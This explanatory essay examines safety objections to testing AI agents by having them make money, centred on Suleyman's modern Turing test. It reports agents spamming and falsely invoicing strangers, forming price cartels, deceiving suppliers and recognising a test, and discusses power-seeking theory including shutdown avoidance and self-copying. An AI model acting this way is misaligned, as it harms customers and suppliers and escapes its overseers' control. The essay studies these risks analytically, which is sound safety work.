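# Safety objections to testing AI by having it make money or gain resources

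## The proposal to test AI by having it make money

The modern Turing test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months, with little human oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested it in 2023, when he was running the start-up Inflection AI. He restated it in January 2026, when he was chief executive of Microsoft AI.

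This proposal is the best-known example of a profit-seeking test, which scores an AI by how much money it makes. Some profit-seeking tests run in a simulation with invented customers and play money, while real-money tests use actual funds, customers and suppliers. Both kinds appeal to people who no longer learn much from exam-style benchmarks. They bother people who work on AI safety, because skill at gaining money without supervision is one of the things safety evaluators look for when checking whether an AI could be dangerous.

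### Agents, training, and what a test can measure

A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a bank account, that takes many steps towards a goal. It works in a loop. The model receives the goal and a description of the situation, then produces an action, such as a search for companies that make mugs. Software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next action, and this repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its definition that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". That condition matters a good deal for a business, because the business isn't the agent's own work if a person checks every email to every supplier.

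Current agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The developer has a model attempt a task many times, and a program, a person or another model grades each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grade often covers only the result. Suppose the score is a shop's profit, and the model raised profit in one attempt by writing clearer product descriptions and in another by inventing customer reviews. Training makes both behaviours more likely unless the grading also penalises invented reviews.

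Test scores influence what developers work on and which versions of a model they keep, even though running a test, such as having a model make money, does not itself change the model's parameters. If a test is scored automatically, developers can also turn it into a training task with little extra effort.

Evaluators also distinguish capability, what an AI is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do when left to choose. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to write a convincing fake invoice by asking for one outright and helping the model do its best. To measure propensity, the evaluator instead gives the model a business to run, including an opportunity to fake an invoice, and counts how often it does so. The modern Turing test is a capability test because it scores only whether the agent ends up with the $1 million. The log of how the agent made the money would also contain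 evidence about propensity, but an evaluator would have to read the log to find it because the score doesn't include it.

### The 2023 article

In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, human judges hold a typed conversation and guess whether the other party is a person or a machine. By 2023 chatbots could more or less pass, but Suleyman told Bloomberg that the test "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand", as Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* reported that June.

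His replacement appeared the next month in MIT Technology Review, ahead of his book *The Coming Wave*. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) gave the AI a one-line instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting "with just a $100,000 investment".

That is a steep target. Multiplying money by ten in six months takes growth of about 47% a month, compounded; in three months it takes about 115%. No ordinary investment comes near that, so the AI would have to build something that a lot of people buy, or else get very lucky. (A single pass would not tell the two apart.)

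The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. Drafting a strategy and some advertising copy, which GPT-4 could already do, would not count. Suleyman gave an example that September in an interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023). The AI looks online for what people like and dislike and invents a product to suit. It contacts a manufacturer, perhaps in China, and negotiates the price and the blueprint. The supplier sends the goods straight to buyers, who find them on Amazon or a similar site, and the AI produces the marketing.

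A human would still give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman did not specify which points, or what the approver should look for, and both greatly affect how safe a run would be. A manager who reads each contract before signing has far more control over the business than one who signs whatever arrives.

Suleyman thought an AI might manage all this within two years if progress was fast. Several of the parts already existed, including AutoGPT, a program that strings together tasks for a language model to carry out, and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. Developers were also working to combine language models with reinforcement-learning agents. AI still lacked a reliable memory, up-to-date data on things like components, and hierarchical planning, the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and keep them all directed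 at it.

The two years ended in July 2025, but Suleyman had already given later dates. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he expected AI to be able to create and run a business within five years, according to a news report, *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. In a later conversation, recounted in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, he gave the date as 2027. Real-money trials have had mixed results. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* describes a one-day trial that lost money.

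Suleyman calls an AI that could pass the test "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI), meaning AI that can carry out complex real-world goals with minimal oversight. He places it between the AI of 2023 and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. He thought public debate was split between those two and missed the stage in the middle, which would arrive sooner than AGI and have enormous effects. An ACI used by a company could lobby, sell, manufacture, hire and plan, with a small team of managers checking its work. It could also help win elections, take enemy territory and hack a rival's systems.

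He told Marketplace that "the goal here is not necessarily to make money" and that the dollar was a convenient unit for measuring progress. When a newspaper's science commentator asked why he had not picked something socially useful, such as a new way of cutting carbon emissions, he replied that a million dollars was a "quick heuristic graspable in a split second", according to the column republished by Today in the Markets. This is a reasonable defence of the test as communication, but a weaker defence of the instruction given to the AI. Even if the tester regards the dollars as a unit of measurement, the AI still has a one-line order to make them.

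### The safety caveat in the original

Suleyman attached a safety warning to the test. He wrote that building and releasing such a system "raises substantial safety issues" and that having agents complete tasks out in the world was "fraught with problems". He wanted "a conversation—and, likely, a pause" before anyone made something like this live. He described the test itself as "a warning that we are in a new phase for AI".

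It would be unfair, then, to say he overlooked the safety objection. His position is still awkward, because the test gives a warning only when an AI passes, and an AI can pass only if someone builds the system, connects it to a bank and a marketplace, and lets it run. That is the step he wanted people to pause before. The fairest reading is probably that he meant the test as a milestone to watch for in systems that companies were going to build anyway, since he said he wanted a simple test because "truly capable models" were approaching. That reading is harder to sustain once developers treat the milestone as a target. The newspaper columnist foresaw this in 2023, warning in Today in the Markets that technical effort gathers around tests set by industry until the test becomes the goal.

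He also described the dangers in fairly general terms. They mostly come from people, since anyone with access to an ACI could pursue almost any aim, with chaotic results. A few months later, researchers at Google DeepMind, the laboratory he had helped to found, raised a different worry, about the target itself. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, including ACI. They liked its emphasis on complex, multi-step tasks that people value, but thought the test might introduce alignment risks "by only targeting fiscal profit". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers and users intend, and almost nobody who asks for a million dollars wants it regardless of the harm to others. They make the point in part of one sentence and don't argue for it, so it is better to treat it as a possible problem than as a finding.

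### The 2026 restatement

In January 2026 Suleyman revived the test in a post on X. He wrote that ACI was the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI, and asked, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, summarised the post on 6 January, and Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes it at greater length. Two months earlier, Suleyman had been arguing for AI that is "subservient to humans" (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025).

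The newer instruction adds the word "legally", which excludes theft and fraud. The 2023 instruction mentioned neither. Because a bank balance can't show whether the agent broke the law to make the money, a tester also has to check the contracts, the advertisements and the tax position before declaring a pass. The new wording still allows conduct that is legal but unpleasant, such as pestering people or selling them things they have misunderstood.

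The 2026 version also omits the retail web platform, so the agent could trade shares or cryptocurrency. It no longer gives a deadline of a few months. Taken literally, an agent could pass by putting the money in an index fund at 10% a year and waiting about 24 years, though he presumably still means months. The human approvals are missing too, but a single post has little room for them, so their absence doesn't show that he has dropped them.

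### How a profit-seeking test differs from an ordinary benchmark

Money is a popular measure of AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work". According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), leaked documents tied Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI to $100 billion in profits. The same paper describes the "Economic Turing Test" favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in which an agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Unlike all of these, Suleyman's proposal gives the AI its own capital and requires it to return more.

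An ordinary benchmark might be a fixed set of mathematics problems with known answers, where all the model can do is answer. The modern Turing test does not list the actions an agent may take. An agent might sell mugs, resell concert tickets or flood a shopping site with near-identical listings, and the tester may learn which only afterwards. This is much of the test's appeal, since real work is similarly open-ended, but it also means that nobody can confirm beforehand that every way of getting a high score is acceptable.

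A business also involves suppliers, customers and competitors, most of whom have not agreed to take part in an experiment and may not know that they are dealing with an AI. The agent can raise its score at their expense, because a dollar from a misled customer counts as much as a dollar from a satisfied one.

The oddest feature of the test is that the agent can spend its score. A model cannot do anything with a mark of 92% in mathematics, but an agent with a million dollars can buy advertising, computing power, staff and lawyers. Safety researchers use the term "resource acquisition" for gaining means like these, which serve many different goals. To reach a tenfold return, the agent will almost certainly have to reinvest its earnings during the test, so an agent that is doing well can do more and more as the months go by.

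These objections apply in full only to tests that use real money. In a simulation the profit isn't real and no customer loses money, although a model that has learned to make simulated money may also be able to make real money. Morris and colleagues argued that any measure of AGI should assess what a system could do without requiring anyone to deploy it, partly because deployment raises ethical and safety concerns. A good simulated business could meet that standard, but Suleyman's test could not because it involves real manufacturers and a real bank account.

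The safety worry is that ranking AI systems by how much money they make with little supervision gives developers a reason to build and keep systems that are best at gaining resources on their own. Safety evaluators treat this ability as a warning sign because an AI that can fund itself is harder to stop if its goals turn out to be wrong.

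## The safety objections, separated and set out as an argument

Critics of profit-seeking tests tend to raise several objections at once. The test might hurt somebody while it runs. It might lead developers to build AI that has dangerous skills or that cheats. If an agent passes, other people may copy it. These objections depend on different facts, so a precaution that addresses one can fail to address another.

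### Four objections

Harm to outsiders is the easiest to show, because it has already happened. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer, and an instruction to make as much money as they could. Over 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, but earned nothing from customers. After receiving complaints about spam, the company stopped the two agents that had sent invoices and cancelled the bills.

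An agent doesn't have to be capable to cause this kind of harm. The spam annoyed people even though the businesses failed, and it would have annoyed them just as much if nobody had looked at the scores. The problem lies in how the tester runs the test, so running it better can fix much of it. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, banned unsolicited approaches to strangers in a later real-money contest. Testers can also avoid the problem by using a simulation, which involves no outsiders.

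Moving the test to a simulation does not answer the objection about dangerous skill. Even if no agent misbehaves and no outsider loses money, developers still end up with AI that is better at raising money and getting things done unsupervised if they keep the agents that earned the most and train the next ones to earn more. Those abilities would be useful to an AI that had turned against its overseers.

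The objection that these tests select for misconduct is separate from the objection about dangerous skill, because two agents with the same skills can differ in what they are willing to do. If one lies to suppliers to get cheaper stock, it finishes with more money, and a developer who looks only at the balance will keep that agent. Testers could address this by reading the logs and disqualifying agents that cheat. That would not address dangerous skill, because an agent could be capable of making a million dollars without cheating.

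Another objection is that people could imitate a successful test. A published pass would show everyone, including people who would take fewer precautions than the original testers, that an AI can pass and probably roughly how. Suleyman himself expected that "eventually nearly everyone will have access to systems like these". Bottleneck Labs lets anyone download the full logs of its seven agents. These help researchers study the agents' misconduct, but would also help imitators if any of the agents had made money. So far there is little worth imitating, but the ambition to have AI make money seems to be spreading. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, has AI models invent businesses and "compete to make the most profit in the real world", though all 15 businesses lost money.

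### The argument in five premises

The two objections about selection share most of their reasoning. Written out, it goes like this:

1. A prominent test becomes a target for developers.
2. To pass the modern Turing test, an agent needs to plan over months, negotiate, and act with little oversight.
3. An AI acting against its overseers would need the same skills.
4. Where misconduct pays and testers rarely catch it, choosing agents by profit favours misconduct.
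5. When the funds are real, the results reach the world outside the test.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that making the test a goal gives developers a reason to build AI with dangerous skills. The conclusion about misconduct depends only on premises 1 and 4, so a critic can be right about one conclusion and wrong about the other.

Suleyman's own article supports premise 1. He writes that the original Turing test was "a rallying call for new researchers" and that everyone knew what they were working toward. If the old test had that effect, a replacement proposed by one of the best-known people in the industry could well have it too.

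Premise 2 comes almost directly from his description of the task, which includes products, contracts and marketing campaigns. Its weakness is that an agent could make its million on one lucky bet without negotiating with anybody.

Theory about why money is useful for nearly any goal supports premise 3, but the overlap in skills is visible without it. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have to pay for computers, persuade people to do things for it, and carry out a long plan before anyone stepped in. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which has agents run a simulated vending machine, says that it also tests the ability to acquire capital, "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". "The same skills" is a bit strong, because a rogue AI would also have to hide, and probably copy itself to other machines, and running a shop gives no practice at either. "Many of the same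 skills" is easier to defend, and the argument works about as well with it.

Premise 4 is conditional, and whether its condition holds depends partly on how the test penalizes misconduct. Suppose an agent earns $50 by inventing a product review, and the tester deducts $500 if they detect it. Inventing reviews is then profitable on average as long as the chance of detection is below 10%. In a test that scores only the final balance, the tester deducts nothing, and the agent loses money only if a customer demands a refund or the marketplace bans it. Simulations suggest that the condition often holds, though not for every kind of misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of one model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, but none fixed prices.

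According to premise 5, a real-money test is worse than a simulation because it can harm real people and leaves the agent with money it can spend. This difference is easy to overstate. If a developer picks a model because it did well in a simulation, and it did well by lying, the model may later lie when customers use it for actual business.

### Measuring, choosing and training

A developer can do three things with a profit score, and the selection argument applies to them very unevenly.

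One use of a profit test is to measure a model without changing it, so that the developer knows more about it. Someone worried about AI gaining resources should usually want this measurement, provided nobody gets hurt while collecting it. A lab that runs a profit test to decide how closely to supervise a model is doing roughly what safety evaluators ask for.

Choosing among models by score is different because it doesn't change any individual model. A developer with 20 candidate versions of a model may release the one that earned the most and drop the rest. Through this selection effect, the model people go on to use has whatever traits helped it win. Businesses can cause the same effect by buying whichever model tops a profit leaderboard, even if the developer never looked at the leaderboard. Selection can only promote a trait that at least one of the candidates already has.

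Training on the score doesn't have that limit. A trick that turned up once in a thousand attempts can become common if it earned money. Training also runs for thousands of rounds, while a choice among versions happens once per release. This is why researchers have trained models to win customers and then checked whether the models became less honest.

An evaluator who publishes a simulation as a measurement has no control over whether developers later choose models by it or train on it.

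### An illustration of choosing by profit

A small calculation shows how strong the effect of choosing can be. The numbers are invented.

Suppose 10% of agents break rules and the rest are honest. Profits are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of $100 for honest agents and $120 for rule-breakers. Both groups have a standard deviation of $20, so luck matters as much as cheating, and many honest agents earn more than many rule-breakers. A developer keeps the 5% of agents with the highest profits.

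The cut-off for the top 5% comes out at about $137. Around 3.3% of honest agents clear it, and so do around 20% of rule-breakers. Multiplying by the size of each group gives

- honest agents: 0.90 × 3.3% ≈ 3% of the whole population
- rule-breakers: 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2% of the whole population

Rule-breakers therefore make up about 40% of the agents the developer keeps, four times their original share, even though the developer doesn't want dishonest agents and doesn't know which ones are dishonest. Stricter selection raises their share further, to about 56% if the developer keeps only the top 1%. If the developer instead fills the next round with copies of the top 5%, whose luck in that round doesn't depend on their luck in the first, and again keeps the top 5%, the share of rule-breakers reaches about 85%.

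The result depends on cheating being worth $20. If it is worth nothing, rule-breakers stay at 10% of the top group. If fines and refunds push their mean down to $80, they fall to about 1%, and the same selection process favours honesty. Much of the dispute about premise 4 is therefore about enforcement. A tester who catches misconduct and fines it can reverse the effect, while one who checks only the bank balance relies on suppliers, customers and the police to catch and punish it.

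### An illustration of passing by luck

The modern Turing test also has a threshold, which creates a problem even if no agent cheats. Another hypothetical example is a gambler who starts with $100,000, bets only at fair odds and wants to reach $1 million.

At fair odds, no betting strategy changes the gambler's expected wealth of $100,000. A probability *p* of finishing with $1 million contributes *p* × $1,000,000 to that expected wealth, and this contribution cannot exceed the total, so *p* is at most 1 in 10. To reach that maximum, the gambler has to play for all or nothing, for instance by staking the full $100,000 on a single bet that pays ten times the stake one time in ten.

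Each gambler has only a 10% chance of passing, but if several take the test, at least one will probably pass. The chance that ten independent gamblers all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance of at least one pass. With 22 gamblers, that chance rises to about 90%, even though the group makes no money on average. An agent that doubles its $100,000 every time creates real value but always fails the test.

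A threshold test therefore rewards risk-taking. If a developer tries ten gamblers and ten steady traders and keeps whichever agents pass, it keeps only gamblers. These agents may lack the skills in premise 2, which weakens the claim that passing demonstrates dangerous ability. But it is still worrying if the test selects agents willing to bet everything they have been given.

The technology site Hackaday raised part of the problem in 2023. It pointed out that people who have made a million dollars often go on to start companies that fail, and asked how many times the AI would have to succeed. Requiring the AI to pass three times in a row would help a lot, since a gambler would do that only one time in a thousand.

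Another remedy is to score average profit, which gives the fair-odds gambler a score of zero. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Petersson's benchmark, averages the final bank balance over five simulated years. Average profit can also produce odd rankings. In Make Me a Million-Bench, which ranked models this way, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the contest's 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and came second with an average loss of $203. A developer who used that ranking to choose a model would have been selecting for caution, which is close to the opposite of what a million-dollar threshold rewards.

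### Do developers treat profit tests as targets?

The argument about selection depends entirely on premise 1. If developers ignore profit tests, a test can only cause harm while it runs or give people ideas.

AI companies do not ignore these benchmarks when their models score well. Petersson published Vending-Bench in February 2025, hoping it would help people prepare for stronger AI systems. Five months later, Elon Musk's company xAI presented the results at the launch of Grok 4, which had finished with double the net worth of its rivals. The skill that Petersson had connected with dangerous scenarios was now a selling point. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports that Musk joked about paying for the company's chips with a million vending machines. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 scored $5,478.16 on Vending-Bench 2, against $573.64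 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VentureBeat.

Advertising a score does not show that a developer trained for it. The best evidence of training comes from Anthropic, which at one point trained its Claude models on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", the latter meaning resistance to other agents that try to cheat them. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8 because it had contributed to dishonesty (Novak, *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, 2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that the new model formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models, used none of their deceptive tactics, and made less money.

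Much of this supports the critics. A leading developer trained its models for business, and the training made them less honest, roughly as one would expect from premises 1 and 4. But training in business skills differs from training to win a particular benchmark, and Anthropic gave up profit when it had to choose between profit and honesty.

That choice had a drawback besides the lower score. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argued that removing the training left the model vulnerable in adversarial situations, which models have to learn to handle eventually. This seems right, since a model that is easy to swindle is not safe to put in charge of money either. The restraint may not have lasted. Two months after Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8, Opus 5 set a new profit record, proved hard to scam, and went back to inventing rival quotes and proposing cartels, though it isn't clear what had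 changed in its training.

The evidence against premise 1 is also fairly good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists about 40 benchmark scores, and none of them measures profit. The model still took first place on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of $15,514.70. OpenAI clearly cares about commercial work, since the announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments" and quotes the trading firm Jane Street on Astra's better "trading intuition". But if OpenAI had been trying to break the Vending-Bench record, it would presumably have mentioned doing so.

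Anthropic's record also shows little sign that it is chasing higher earnings on these tests. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small real shop, and Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained a model as a shopkeeper. Its newer models don't reliably earn more than its older ones. For example, Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 on Vending-Bench 2, down from about $11,200 for Opus 5.

A well-known test can influence models even if no developer targets it, because later models learn from articles and papers about it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 worked out that it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the paper, such as the fact that each product has a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. This did not obviously help the model. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint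 as an exam question, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

So premise 1 holds in a mild form. Developers advertise their good profit scores, and at least one has trained on business skills, but there is no good evidence that any of them trains on a profit test itself. The incentive could grow, because there is still plenty of room to compete. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year on Vending-Bench 2, four times the best AI score. Making a real million dollars would also attract much more publicity than running a simulated vending machine.

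### Replies to the argument

Defenders of profit tests can point out that being able to do harm doesn't make a model inclined to do it. Locksmith exams test skills that a burglar could use, but we don't consider the exams dangerous. GPT-6 Astra is a decent example of this difference. It earned far more on Vending-Bench 2 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in an OpenAI test of whether a model strays beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, Astra did so in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%. That test involved hacking tasks, so it isn't evidence of how Astra treats its suppliers, but the results show that a model can get better at making money while becoming better behaved in other ways.

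The reply refutes the claim that a pass would prove an AI dangerous, but it has less force against the selection argument. While models are bad at gaining resources, a developer can be wrong about their inclinations without much harm, and each increase in skill makes that mistake more harmful. People also trust locksmiths partly because they know a lot about how locksmiths behave, and because a locksmith who breaks the law can go to prison. The reply doesn't refute premise 4, which is already about inclination rather than skill.

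A more economic reply is that lawful profit usually requires serving customers, since people won't pay for nothing and bad products get bad reviews. Make Me a Million-Bench offers some support. Fable's revenue came mostly from same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, which customers needed urgently, and it refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon entered made-up birth dates twice and finished last. With five businesses per model, this is closer to an anecdote than a finding, but it is what we would expect if the reply were right.

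But the forces that keep ordinary businesses honest are slow. Reputation and repeat custom matter over years, and a lawsuit can take longer than the few months Suleyman first allowed. An agent that will close its shop the day it reaches a million has less reason to care about any of these. Customers also can't see how the agent treats its suppliers. The "usually" in this reply may not apply here, because a tenfold return in a few months is not a usual profit, and the agents that achieve it may be the ones that found an unusual way. Even if an agent earned the million honestly, the objection about dangerous skill would remain.

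The strongest reply is that companies will build such agents whether or not a test exists. Andon Labs expects models to manage entire businesses soon. The reporter Kenrick Cai, covering the launch of Gemini 3, wrote that the AI race had shifted from benchmarks towards money-making applications, under pressure from investors. On this view, the test adds almost no incentive to build such agents, and refusing to run it only delays learning what they do.

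This is a convincing case for measuring, but a weaker one for turning the measurement into a prize, because the test requires something slightly different from what businesses want to buy. A company that wants an agent to process invoices has good reason to limit what the agent can do and to keep a person in charge of payments. The modern Turing test requires an agent that can invent a business and run it with almost no supervision, so a developer who trains for the test is increasing the kind of autonomy that many paying customers would rather restrict.

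Still, GPT-6 Astra's record should make critics less confident that a test makes much difference. If general training produces the most profitable model as a by-product, models will gain the dangerous skill even without a public test, and the test may speed this up only slightly. This weakens the objection about misconduct less, because developers can make a model more capable without rewarding it for lying to suppliers. Whether they reward lying depends on what they choose to score.

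## Why the ability to gain resources counts as dangerous

The objection about dangerous skill depends on premise 3, that an AI acting against its overseers would need the skills that a profit-seeking test rewards. Part of the case for this premise is a theory about goals that long predates chatbots. The rest is about the more practical matter of what an AI could do once it can cover its own running costs.

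### Why almost any goal gives a reason to want money

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would develop "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless people designed them carefully. He used "drive" to mean a tendency rather than a feeling. He was arguing against the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal must be harmless.

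*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to get both, and its goal of winning at chess doesn't rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the thesis of instrumental convergence. He called a means convergent if it raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. Money is about the clearest example, since a chess robot and a famine charity could both do a lot with a million dollars.

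In a profit-seeking test, however, the agent pursues money because its instructions tell it to. If an agent whose only job is to tidy a company's files starts taking freelance work to rent extra servers, it is seeking money without being told to, as instrumental convergence predicts. A profit test gives almost no evidence about whether a model would do this, because the instruction already explains the earning. The test might still reveal related behaviour, since an agent that has to reach a million dollars would have a reason to take computing power it isn't allowed to use, or to stop the tester from ending the run early.

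### POWER, a mathematical version

Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made it precise for a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

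Each reward function represents a possible goal, so a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. To measure this for a state *s*, draw a reward function at random and work out V(*s*), the largest total reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect. Subtract R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* at the outset, because the agent did nothing to get it. Then average the result over all the reward functions that might come up, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns a discounted total into an average per step. In symbols:

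POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here E stands for the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with three states, in a world where every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1:

- **Off.** The agent can never leave. It collects the same random reward at every step, and a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
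- **Tethered.** The agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come straight back after each visit. It gets the better of two random rewards on odd steps (2/3 on average) and its home reward on even steps (1/2 on average). POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.
- **Free.** The agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. It gets the better of two random rewards at every step, so POWER is 2/3.

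Money works a bit like extra neighbouring states, because it lets the agent do things it otherwise couldn't. If an agent can move to any of *n* states and stay there, the same calculation gives a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one state to two adds about 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. So in this toy world an agent has a strong reason to get some options and a much weaker reason to get all of them. (That depends on the rewards being evenly spread. An agent that wants one very expensive thing would keep saving.)

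POWER also depends on which reward functions are likely, so Turner and colleagues asked what holds for most of them. They take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. If one state offers a copy of everything another state offers, plus something more, at least half of the shuffles that favour one of the two states favour the one with more options. They also proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and, in many environments, to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's usual score, make it best to avoid the ghosts, because dying leaves the player in a single "game over" state for good.

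"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

### How far the theory reaches

An optimal policy takes the best possible action every time, and no trained model does that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and that real-world agents can rarely see everything relevant to a decision. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) answered part of the objection by studying many decision-making methods, from optimal to random. Many of these are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them towards a different outcome. Retargetable methods have power-seeking tendencies similar to those of optimal policies.

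Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a harder problem with counting shuffles. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, but most shuffles of his values would favour one of the crimes. Since nobody gets their values by shuffling, this is no evidence of how likely he was to become a criminal. Thorstad then imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

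This criticism seems right if the theorems are taken as predictions. Turner and colleagues concede part of it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage power-seeking, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

Thorstad also objects to the inference that AI systems will pursue whatever is useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

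In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what follows from rationality alone by considering agents with randomly selected desires. He finds some biases, such as towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving their current desires. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. These two findings are compatible because earning money takes time and closes off other things the agent could have done.

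Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds a "grain of truth" in the thesis. If one position lets an agent do better at every possible goal, any rational agent with preferences will choose it, and he suggests that extra money, energy or computing power can come close to this. But most real choices trade one sort of ability for another. A version of his proof uses four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest should choose A, because it is then certain to get something it likes, compared with a 5 in 6 chance in B. An agent that likes just one outcome should choose B, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead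 of 1/3. We therefore can't say which position is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world with many competing parties. An agent with an online shop and a million dollars plainly has many competitors.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that most capable AI systems would seek money unprompted. They do much less to weaken premise 3, which requires only that money-making skill would help an AI whose goals had gone wrong. Thorstad agrees that money helps with many goals. Power-seeking also doesn't have to be the usual result to be worth worrying about. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of it in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough. Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is that he has other values,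 but a test that scores only profit gives such values no weight.

### What language models write when asked

Thorstad supports his more hopeful view by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and rejected his suggestion of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

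*InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, collects the same sort of evidence more systematically, with less reassuring results. A model answers 76 written scenarios, and a grader model labels each answer according to whether it shows instrumental convergence. In one run, GPT-4o graded its own answers and labeled 54% of them as showing it. The rate was 95% in scenarios about evading shutdown and 85% in those about running extra copies of itself, but 10% for hacking and zero for deception.

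The benchmark scores only text. A model that writes that it would copy itself to another server hasn't done so, and may not be able to. Some prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps is partly just answering the question. The benchmark's description mentions resource acquisition, but none of its six categories is specifically about seeking money.

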